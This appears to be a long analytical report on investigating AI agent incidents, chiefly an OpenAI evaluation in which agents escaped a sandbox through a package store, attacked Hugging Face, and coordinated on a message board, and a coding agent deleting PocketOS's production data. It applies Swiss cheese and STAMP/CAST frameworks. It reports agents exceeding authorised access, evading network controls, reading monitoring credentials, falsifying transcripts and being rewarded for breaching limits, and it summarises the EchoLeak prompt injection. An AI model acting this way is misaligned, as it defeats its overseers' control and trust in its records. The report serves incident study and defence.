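OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how well the safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had responded. The most detailed independent evidence about the incident concerns the agents because the inquiry was set up to examine them. The report's focus on the agents is therefore not evidence that they explain everything, which matters a good deal when assessing the claim that the model went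 rogue.

OpenAI used its right to remove non-public information. It limited the researchers to thirty verbatim extracts from the reasoning traces, down from more than a hundred in their private report, so many of the published "quotations" are paraphrases. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The researchers state that, apart from the places they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues add in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation will feel the same pressure.

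### Motive and awareness

To study motive, the researchers had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An attacker could have several motives. According to this analysis, 97 of the 100 were interested in the scorer (its source code, information about it or direct access to it), and 89 were interested in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. The analysis also identified 66 that sought credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly, 25 that were assigned by another agent and 21 that were helping other agents.

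With only one main motive allowed per agent, the analysis labelled about 60 per cent of agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as looking for solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want old records to learn how the scorer worked. The ranking could easily change on a second reading, but the overall picture is more secure because the agents' messages and assignments support it. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but it also describes agents that were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the grader.

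Neither motive resembles the independent ambition that "rogue" tends to suggest. The agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, by means that the test forbade. Their instructions required them to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so the claim that they departed from their instructions is about as well established as such a claim can be. The one complication is that agents on the board also received requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. In an example OpenAI gives, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

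The finding on awareness is worded as clearly but rests on fewer transcripts. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers found strong evidence that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended, and no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack fell outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The sample dates from the first visit, when the researchers had only transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion, so it is weak evidence of how common such awareness was among all 1,200 agents on the board.

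A later search of the full collection for agents that had tried to alert a human found between three and six that considered it and none that did. According to the AI analysis, some treated reporting as outside their task and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the authority. An investigator who considered only whether the model went rogue would attribute this to bad character, but it could equally be a reason to ask whether OpenAI had given the agents a way to report a problem.

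### When the subject can alter the record

Some of the agents could alter part of their own transcripts during a run, whereas a flight recorder can't be edited during a flight. Because the agents could do this, about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified tool results.

The agents developed the technique in stages. On 9 July an agent showed others how to run a background process that watched for a chosen word in a command and inserted false text before the real output. By 11 July agents could also suppress the real output. A few hours later one of them paused the process that handled tool calls and substituted a fake one, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In a typical test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

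The falsifications discovered were small, and other facts also limit the damage to the evidence. An agent had to set up the deception with commands that remained visible in its transcript. The searches found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. Many agents also aimed to erase what they had already done, but the logs they could edit were not the ones OpenAI had kept, and the researchers found no successful erasure. They also found no agents altering their own reasoning traces.

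Less reassuringly, an earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. The researchers came across examples on their third visit, while analysing that search further, and only then added a search specifically for tampering. If OpenAI had invited them only twice, they would probably have published a report that treated every transcript as genuine. This gives investigators a reason to rank records by how much the agent could influence them. Network and server logs that other companies keep come first, then the developer's own transcripts, then logs inside the agent's container, which agents routinely tried to edit.

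### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose organising such an inquiry by dividing the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups, borrowing from aviation's methods for studying human error.

System factors are the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffold, all fixed before the agent starts work. Contextual factors are the task definition, the tools and the information that reaches the agent on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with all this. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a sound choice wrongly. In this framework, cognitive errors are observable flaws in behaviour, and the term does not assume a human-like mind. It treats them as the factors closest to the incident and as results of the other two groups.

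Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The scaffold failed to filter the email or block the output (system), and an attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read (context). The model either failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or recognised them and obeyed anyway (cognitive). Public information could not show which of the two happened, and finding out would require the reasoning trace. The remedy might depend on which it was.

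In the PocketOS incident, the over-powerful token is a contextual factor, because the framework lists excessive tool access as a cause in its own right. The unchecked assumption about staging is a cognitive error, and the rule that mentioned git but not storage is a weakness in the instructions. "The model went rogue" describes only the cognitive error and leaves out the token and the instructions.

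To test such hypotheses, the framework asks for three kinds of record:

| Record | What it should contain | Use in the two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, reasoning traces, actions and timestamps for each component | Could test whether the PocketOS agent wrote down its guess before it sent the request |
| System documentation and access | Model version, change logs, scaffold code and, for serious cases, access to the model itself | Would let outsiders rerun the model that led the attack on Hugging Face |
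| Tool information | What each tool allows, how the agent gained access to it, and its state before and after | Would record where the PocketOS agent found the token and what the token permitted |

Even OpenAI could not supply all of this. Its transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions, which Wijk and his co-authors had to reconstruct. They also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. A small firm may be able to supply less. Ezell and his co-authors note that some developers delete logs after a fixed period (30 days by default at Anthropic when they wrote) and that certain customers can arrange for no logs to be stored. They recommend keeping full logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation.

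The OpenAI case exposes a gap in the framework. The aviation scheme it cites as a model has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but the framework's own list has no clear equivalent. The on-call advice of 27 June to let the run continue was not a property of the system, part of the agent's context or a cognitive error by the agent, so an investigator could fill in every category and still leave out the people who were watching the run.

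### Who should investigate

Soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, METR called for a more formal process, The Decoder reports. AI companies would keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then look for the root cause by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and ask whether the developer's planned remedy would address it.

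This needs far more access than OpenAI granted. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Wijk and his co-authors got transcripts and interviews. The only public account of the training is OpenAI's. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

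METR's "root cause" is also narrower than a safety engineer would like. Its question about active safeguards covers more than the model, but the deeper part of the inquiry examines training and could stop there. An investigation would need a broader scope to cover a company's decisions about staffing, alerts and restarts.

Arnold and Llerena, two critics of the current arrangement quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body for serious AI incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the OpenAI incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* describes an independent agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other forms of transport. It does not need an airline's consent to investigate.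 The NTSB determines probable causes and issues recommendations to prevent a recurrence, a task that does not limit it to examining the aircraft.

State attorneys general can already compel companies to disclose information. CyberScoop reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, after 15 state attorneys general had asked for more details. But a prosecutor looks for violations of the law, and a company preparing its defence has reason to disclose as little as it can. (Just culture addresses how to protect people who report mistakes.)

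A body like the NTSB could set its own scope, demand the records of the June alert, and publish without the company's approval. But it would still have difficulty reading those records. Arnold and Llerena expect it to work with outside experts such as METR. METR's researchers had nearly complete transcripts, but they had to leave most of the reading to one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

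## The Swiss cheese model: barriers and whether they fail together

An investigator who wants to look past the agent can examine the defences. In *Human error*, James Reason (2000) told doctors to ask, after an accident, how and why the defences had failed rather than who had blundered.

Reason wrote that dangerous technologies have many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others depend on people, such as pilots and surgeons, or on procedures. He compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese because each has weaknesses, like holes, though these keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

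The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and procedure violations, and their effect is usually brief. At Chernobyl, operators broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, managers and procedure writers, and can go unnoticed for years. Some make errors more likely, as when a hospital ward is short of staff. Others leave a lasting hole in a defence, as when nobody trusts an alarm.

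A latent condition can come from a decision that was not a mistake. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) recounts that Reason first wrote of latent "errors" and changed the word to allow for this, on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. The design of Railway's API is an example. By Abdelwahab's account, the API had always carried out any request with a valid credential, and customers' automated deployment programs relied on this. Such programs send only the requests that somebody wrote into them. Immediate deletion became much more dangerous once agents that compose their own requests could find the same credentials.

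In this scheme, an AI agent takes the place of the front-line worker, and the PocketOS agent's delete command is the active failure. Accidents can also happen without an active failure. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, in which the crews did nothing unsafe and both accidents resulted from management decisions before launch.

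### Why another layer may add little

The slices come from nuclear engineering. In 1987, Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub to represent defence in depth, the practice of placing several protections one behind another, and Reason added the holes. Readers could easily conclude from the drawing that every extra slice makes a system safer.

Reason's own theory suggests that adding a layer can also add weaknesses. He called latent conditions "resident pathogens" and proposed in 1988 that a more complex system can contain more of them. A new layer brings its own software, credentials and alarms, which somebody has to maintain. He also thought that a simple system with poor defences was more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences, so he wasn't arguing against layers. But a layer's value depends heavily on whether it fails at the same times as the others.

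Some arithmetic with assumed numbers shows how heavily. Suppose that four barriers each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from one shared cause that disables all four at once. That cause operates 1 per cent of the time, and each barrier fails for reasons of its own another 9 per cent of the time. The chance of losing all four is then roughly

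0.01 + 0.09⁴ = 0.01 + 0.00007 ≈ 0.01

or about one in 100. Each barrier is individually as good as before, yet they fail together 100 times as often.

Two independent barriers with the same failure rate would protect the system as well as these four. Adding a fifth barrier that is vulnerable to the shared cause would hardly help, because the 0.01 chance of a shared failure would remain. An independent fifth barrier would cut the joint failure rate to about one in 1,000. Removing the shared cause from the original four would cut it to about one in 15,000.

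### PocketOS, barrier by barrier

At least six barriers might have prevented or limited the loss at PocketOS.

| Barrier | Did it exist on 24 April? | Could it enforce anything? | Who left the gap, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the agent | Yes, in Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules | No, the model could read a rule and still break it | Cursor and PocketOS, when they wrote the rules (dates unknown) |
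| Token scope | Partly: Railway's tokens could have limits by project or environment, but not by operation | Yes, Railway's server checks each token | Railway, when it designed the tokens; PocketOS, when it created an account-wide token and left it in a file (dates unknown) |
| Confirmation or delay before deletion | Only in Railway's dashboard | Yes, wherever Railway applied it | Railway, when it built the API; it closed the gap within about a week of the incident |
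| Separation of staging from production | Yes, for anyone using a limited credential | Not against an account-wide token | PocketOS, when it created the token |
| Separate backups | Partly: Railway had offsite copies, and PocketOS had an old external one | They could limit a loss but not stop a deletion | Railway, when it made deletion of a volume extend to its backups; PocketOS, by making no newer external copy after about January |
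| Human approval | Cursor advertised it, but nobody approved this command | Yes, if the scaffold waits for an answer | Probably whoever configured Cursor at PocketOS, and perhaps Cursor itself (date unknown) |

The written instructions were the weakest of these barriers. Crane and the news site Techzine both conclude that rules in a prompt are not an enforceable control. By Hopkins's reasoning, each failed barrier is a necessary cause, because the accident would not have happened if any one of them had worked. The failure of the written rule was therefore as much a cause as the lack of a delay. But Hopkins also advises concentrating on causes that somebody can control. Railway could change its server so that no agent could delete a volume immediately, whatever the agent believed, while nobody could be sure that a better-worded rule would have stopped this agent.

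The choice of token may have mattered less than both sides suggest. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises PocketOS for keeping the token in its code, and Abdelwahab writes that a token with the right scope existed. But the web addresses that Crane's token managed probably belonged to live services. If so, he would have needed a token that worked in production, and that token could also have deleted the production volume. Preventing this would have required limiting which operations the token could perform.

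Crane wants every destructive request to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet this requirement because an agent can do it. Confirmation by text message to a person would, provided the agent can't read that person's messages. Railway instead chose to delay deletions, which it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). A delay works even against an agent that can answer every prompt, but somebody has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. Crane noticed almost immediately because his customers used the database every day, but a company that lost an archive it opens once a quarter might not notice in time.

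Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab establishes whether staging and production were properly separate to begin with. The agent wrote afterwards that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

The offsite backups did work. Railway keeps them for hardware failures and natural disasters, but they also saved PocketOS's data after a different kind of failure, though too late to help Saturday's customers.

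There is little evidence about human approval. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that over-reliance or hubris by whoever set up Cursor may explain why the agent needed no approval, but Crane does not describe the relevant settings. The deletion request carried a valid token, so Railway's identity check worked as designed and let the agent through. The commentary is therefore wrong to call the request "unauthenticated".

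### What the gaps had in common

PocketOS was less protected than a list of six barriers suggests, because some of them failed together. The account-wide token bypassed two at once, because a credential that covers everything works in both staging and production. Railway's deletion path bypassed another two, because the call that skipped the delay also removed access to the ordinary backups. Mondaq's commentary counts the missing confirmation and the lost backups as separate failures, but the same request exposed both.

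PocketOS also depended on one provider, Railway, which issued the tokens, ran the database, carried out the deletions and stored the backups. Other companies held the records that helped most on Saturday. Nobody had set these up as backups, but a deletion at Railway couldn't affect them.

In the other incident, OpenAI removed the shared credential for the package store from new work in early July, but the agents still got out because the store remained a weak point for every workload that could reach it. On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got past them by exploiting the package store. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the store from this environment.

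A similar problem arises when a developer has one copy of a model do the work and another copy review it. If the worker assumes that a volume belongs to staging, the reviewer may well assume so too, because it has the same training and reads the same text. The reviewer's average accuracy would not reveal this. Suppose the worker issues a dangerous command in one task out of ten, and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of dangerous commands in general. If it misses the worker's dangerous commands at that same rate, one task in 100 will contain an undetected one. If it misses half of them, the rate is one in 20. A developer can find out which figure is closer by testing the reviewer on the worker's actual mistakes. A different model would probably share fewer of the worker's errors, and a simple program that holds every deletion would share almost none.

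### How people use the model for AI

Writers on AI safety mostly use the Swiss cheese model as design advice. They recommend combining layers such as red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security, transparency and safety culture, so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. This works only where the layers have different weaknesses. Safety culture also fits poorly as a slice, because it affects how well people maintain all the other layers, whereas anomaly detection can lead someone to stop an event in progress. In Reason's terms, a poor culture is a latent condition, and drawing it as one more slice hides that it can weaken every slice at once.

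Mondaq's commentary recommends that companies using agents adopt narrow permissions, human approval for destructive actions, safeguards at the cloud provider, isolated backups, logs, and a switch that stops the agent. A company could adopt all of these and still depend on one provider or one administrator account for most of them.

Railway now steers agents towards a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't go rogue on this connection. That may be true, but the connection doesn't stop an agent that finds an old token on a disk from calling the API directly.

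OpenAI's technical report calls for multiple, overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, so that a group of agents would have to defeat them all at once. An agent that keeps searching may be able to defeat them one at a time, and the arithmetic above does not account for this. OpenAI also expects agents to attack the controls themselves. On 19 July, agents read the credentials for its monitoring tool, which was not independent of the system where those credentials were stored.

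In OpenAI's account, gaps in a company's defences can open through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, much like Reason's moving holes. OpenAI therefore recommends that companies have their own AI agents attack their defences continually. Some similarity between tester and attacker is useful here, because the tester will tend to find the gaps that a similar model would exploit, but it may miss those that a different attacker would find.

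### Criticisms and Reason's replies

Some critics find the model too vague to use, because it gives no rule for what counts as a slice or a hole. The PocketOS incident supports this criticism, since Mondaq's commentary lists four failures where the table above has six barriers. Even people who know the model disagree about what its diagram means. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey in which Perneger showed the diagram to health professionals who were comfortable using it. Only half understood the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes.

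One remedy is to specify where to look. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and the organisation. The advice of 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue belongs to the supervision level. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute his model, but replied that he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense and cared more about practical usefulness. That is a fair defence of a teaching aid, but Perneger's results cast some doubt on the model's usefulness as a common language.

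Hindsight is a more serious problem for investigators, because anyone who looks hard enough after an accident will find a latent condition. In *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) complained of a "tenacious and dogmatic search" for latent conditions, and feared a witch-hunt for distant offenders in cases where ordinary human error was the main cause. Reason had already written in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards remote causes. He still thought latent conditions were worth looking for, because people can find and correct them before an accident, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

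At PocketOS this holds for the deletion path, which Railway had documented before the incident. It is less clear for the token, since Crane says he had no idea what it could do. It is also not known how many other Railway customers had the same gaps and lost nothing. An investigator would need that number to judge how dangerous each gap was.

Critics also object to the picture's fixed slices and straight arrow. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, reports complaints that the picture is simple and static, though Reason's text describes the holes as constantly moving. Hollnagel and Dekker take the arrow to mean that causes follow one another in a line. Leveson equates the model with Heinrich's dominoes and adds that it assumes barriers are independent. Hopkins rightly replies that a falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas Reason expected the next barrier to hold. He concedes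 in a footnote that barriers often depend on one another but says this "is not the fault of the model".

People multiply the barriers' failure probabilities as if the barriers failed independently, partly because of how the Swiss cheese model is usually drawn. The familiar drawing shows only a row of separate slices, which gives readers little reason to doubt that assumption. A fuller version in Reason's 1997 book also shows workplace and organisational conditions beneath the barriers, with paths leading up to them.

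Reason continued to regard his model as systemic, and Larouzee and Le Coze agree because it includes senior managers' decisions. They also found a largely forgotten version from 1995, which Reason soon dropped. That version has two-way arrows for feedback and describes an accident as a loss of control over risks, which is close to the idea on which Leveson later built STAMP.

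## STAMP and CAST: an accident as a loss of control

Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a problem of control. An investigator using it asks who or what was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, and why that control was too weak. Broken parts and human errors still count as causes, but the investigator also asks why the controls didn't handle them.

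### Constraints, controllers and feedback

In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system and can't be assessed by inspecting the parts one at a time. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, while its package store had one because it had to fetch software. Each arrangement made sense by itself, but together they gave the agents a possible way out of the sandbox.

A designer who follows STAMP writes down safety constraints, which are limits the system must always stay within. In a chemical plant, one constraint might be that reactor pressure never exceeds a certain value. In a hacking test, one would be that the agents can't reach any computer outside the test. An accident happens when parts of the system interact in a way that breaks a constraint. Leveson therefore judges risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas traditional methods combine the probability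 of failures with their severity.

A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and controllers form layers. A government regulates a company, the company's managers set rules and budgets for a plant, and the plant's operators run the equipment, often through automation. Instructions travel down and information travels up. For each manager, Leveson adds to the diagram their responsibility, their authority to act on it, and their accountability for the result.

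Every layer works through the same loop. The controller takes an action, the process changes, and feedback returns to the controller, which uses it to update its process model (its beliefs about the state of the process) and then acts again. The loop can go wrong when the controller decides badly despite having a correct process model. The model may also be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is false, late or missing. Or the equipment that carries out the action may fail.

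At PocketOS, the agent was a controller and the storage volume was part of the process it controlled. The faulty process model was the agent's assumption that the volume belonged to staging, which by its own account it had guessed and not checked.

### The explosion at Moerdijk

In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. The operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas, although everyone had believed the two could not react. Every safety device worked as designed until the reactor burst, including a protection system that closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it and so trapped the gas.

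The operators had increased the heat and not responded to alarms, and many inquiries would have stopped there. Leveson examines what the operators believed. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They also thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, because no instrument showed how fast the temperature was rising. They had no training in restarts, and the automatic control system helped them little because it was set up for normal operation.

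The mistaken belief about the catalyst came from early tests, which had shown that it did not react with ethylbenzene. Its composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, even after the new catalyst had caused incidents at other Shell installations. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper.

Leveson sorts such causes into three levels: the events themselves, the conditions that led directly to them, and the systemic weaknesses that allowed those conditions. The trapped gas is at the first level, the missing temperature information is at the second, and Shell's poor control over changes is at the third.

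### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In debates about AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to an AI system that acts outside human authority and that people can't readily stop or correct. OpenAI used the phrase in this sense when it called the break-in a "warning shot" for loss-of-control incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

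Leveson uses "loss of control" in a broader and less dramatic sense. The Moerdijk accident qualifies, although the reactor had no aims of its own and the operators could have used manual trip switches. The PocketOS incident also qualifies, although the agent obediently answered Crane's questions after deleting his data.

The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits her definition but only partly fits the AI-safety one. The agents acted against their instructions and got out again after OpenAI had repaired the package store, but responders were able to stop the runs once they decided to on 19 July. OpenAI apparently could have ended the tests all along, and a STAMP analysis has to explain why it didn't do so sooner.

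### How CAST works

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened. A sister method, STPA, looks for dangerous actions beforehand. A CAST investigation has five steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards that led to them and the constraints that should have prevented the hazards. Set out the events without judging anyone, and ask why the technical safeguards did not stop them.
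2. Draw the control structure, with each controller's responsibilities, possible actions and sources of feedback.
3. Take the controllers one by one, starting with those closest to the process. Establish what each did or failed to do, what it believed, and why its decision seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Examine the structure as a whole for weaknesses that no single controller explains, such as poor communication, changes over time, safety culture and commercial pressure.
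5. Recommend changes to the structure, give each one to somebody with the authority to make it, and check later whether it worked.

The third step guards against hindsight bias. Investigators can't treat "the operator should have noticed" as a finding until they know what the operator could see and what it seemed to mean to the operator at the time.

### Losses, hazards and controllers at OpenAI

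The main losses were the theft of Hugging Face's data and credentials and the compromise of OpenAI's research systems. Two hazards preceded them. Agents could act on computers outside their task, and agents that should have been isolated could share information. The safety constraints forbid both hazards and require OpenAI to stop the run if either appears and find out why before restarting it. Both hazards existed by 26 May, 46 days before the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server.

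Five controllers matter most. The agents controlled the commands they ran and got feedback from the output of those commands and from other agents' messages. The evaluation team chose the tasks, the instructions, the scoring and how much each agent could reason, and received scores as feedback. On-call responders investigated alerts. Security leaders were in charge of detection and response and relied on what responders told them. Company management set priorities and staffing and was responsible for the conditions under which tests could run.

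This structure is partly inference, because OpenAI's technical report mentions these functions but not who answered to whom. A full CAST would also include JFrog, Hugging Face's security staff and the governments that regulate AI companies.

Different people in the control structure saw different warning signs on different dates, although the Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as a single observer.

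### 26 May: an internal team sees the message board

The agents that got onto the internet on 26 May had learned from failed attempts that the direct route did not work, and from other agents' notes that another route existed. Many of them needed a file or information for their task and believed that someone or something outside their sandbox could provide it.

At about that time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, so it had evidence of both hazards. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what its members believed, whom they told or what they decided. It is also unclear whether anyone noticed the separate agents creating a repository on Hugging Face's site that evening.

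These were training runs, so the evaluation team that later ran ExploitGym may have had no reason to hear about them. Nothing public suggests that the on-call responders heard about them. Security leaders still did not know about the board in July. It is unknown whether company management knew.

The warning had no effect. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's reconstructed timeline, an agent's request reached the package store's own internal interface on 12 June. By 17 June agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second copy of the store, and on 26 June they were sharing exact instructions for getting out.

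### 27 June: responders find the cause and let the run continue

The alert on 27 June reached the right people, who correctly traced it to the ExploitGym agents and their message board but advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI has not explained this advice. One plausible explanation is that a search for open connections looks normal in a hacking test, much as alarms looked normal to the operators at Moerdijk. If so, the responders had accurate facts but interpreted them as harmless because of their process model.

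They also seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator rights over the store the previous evening and created two accounts for themselves, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. OpenAI writes that responders found evidence of such an account "this time" when they investigated on 5 July, which implies that they hadn't found it in June. Checking the store's user list on 27 June might have changed their advice before the agents first ran their own code in the store two days later.

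The word "advised" implies that someone else had to decide, but OpenAI does not say who. The evaluation team may have asked whether it had to stop, or it may never have heard about the alert. The responders' findings about the message board did not reach the security leaders, and there is no public evidence that they reached company management.

### 5 to 7 July: leaders repair the store and the tests resume

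When the store went down, responders found the unauthorised account, repositories no employee had set up, and plug-ins that could run commands. Security leaders could see from this that someone had taken over the store. Their repairs suggest they believed the problem was a software flaw combined with a shared credential.

These repairs fitted that belief, but they didn't address the agents' habit of looking for such routes. The model had already learned in training to use a store like the one OpenAI changed. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, about twelve hours after coming online, the rebuilt store rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. It isn't known whether anyone was watching, but an observer could have taken the rejections as proof that the repair worked or as a sign that something was still trying to get out.

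OpenAI had preserved the old store's files, so the messages the rebuild cleared probably still existed in that copy, but nobody in charge knew they were worth reading.

This conflicts with an August report in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July, then revoked the agents' ability to post. If Fortune is right, OpenAI restarted the tests knowing that its agents had been communicating, which was a failure of judgement, whereas in OpenAI's later account its leaders lacked that information. OpenAI's account is more specific, and Fortune may have compressed events, but OpenAI also has an interest in its account being believed. The internal incident record of 5 July would probably show which is right.

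Security specialists have judged the restart harshly. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security expert Jake Williams calls the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence", since the security team knew that agents were exploiting the store. His point about monitoring holds even if the leaders did not know about the message board, because they knew about the takeover by 5 July. Just culture addresses whether individual staff deserve blame.

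Tests resumed on 7 July. The evaluation team presumably believed the environment was safe again, but it is not known what the team had been told, who approved the restart, or on what evidence. From then until 19 July there was almost no useful feedback. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests.

### Tasks that the agents could not complete

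The evaluation team controlled the agents largely through the tasks it gave them. If an agent can't complete a task by permitted means and keeps trying, only forbidden means remain. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents had no safe exit from such tasks. It also gave some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy. It found that agents could become more likely to join the message board as their tasks got harder and their reasoning got longer.

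OpenAI had the information to anticipate this. The ExploitGym paper warned of impossible tasks, and OpenAI's results would have shown which tasks none of its models had solved. But the company describes checking for unsolved tasks during its investigation, and it is unclear whether the evaluation team knew about them beforehand. Unsolved tasks are not necessarily impossible, and a test of maximum ability needs hard tasks. The team could still have let agents submit "this flaw can't be exploited" as an answer.

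The agents also had a faulty process model. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag, as the paper described and their instructions implied. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and nothing the agents could legitimately see would have corrected that belief.

False feedback had also shaped the model during training. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. OpenAI writes that the model received a positive reward in cases like this. The feedback was false because it rewarded a breach of limits as good work. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

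### Weaknesses of the whole structure

The internal team in May, the responders in June and the leaders in July each had part of the explanation, but apparently nobody was responsible for combining them. OpenAI's categories may have made this harder. Its technical report concedes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual types of safety or security incident, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company at first understood even the break-in mainly as a security issue. The category matters because people investigating a security issue will look for the hole that let an intruder through, while people investigating model behaviour will ask what the agents were trying to do and whether they will try again.

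Like Shell with its catalyst, OpenAI relied on an assumption that had gone out of date. It had tested and validated its sandbox, but then trained a model to persist and to work with other agents, and put that model in the same kind of sandbox. The earlier tests showed little about how well the sandbox would hold against many agents that kept trying and shared what they learned.

There is less evidence about management. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before leaving, argues that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear. He wants AI companies to draw on experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. Robinson is a critic and Bonta is suing the company. They may still be right,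 but neither claim establishes what managers knew on 7 July or whether a deadline influenced the restart.

A CAST investigator would settle such questions by interviewing the people involved. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers about the agents, but their agreement did not cover the company's response. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report contains no reasoning from its employees. As a result, the public knows more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than about why people let the tests continue.

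### Three sets of recommendations

CAST leads to a longer list of fixes than just retraining or withdrawing the model, which is what an investigator who blamed a rogue model would do. OpenAI's own plan overlaps with much of that list.

| Weakness | "Rogue model" remedy | CAST remedy | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks with no way out | Train the model to respect limits | Screen tasks, accept "impossible" as an answer, and give agents a way to reach a person | Reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
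| Warnings that stayed with one team | None | Give one person or team every sign that agents have crossed a boundary | Set levels of severity and name the teams that must respond |
| A restart after a purely technical repair | Withdraw the model | Require an explanation of why the agents looked for a way out | Define who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |
| Tests without monitoring of reasoning | Monitor this model | Monitor every run in which an agent has tools | Monitor the reasoning and actions of advanced models in training and tests |
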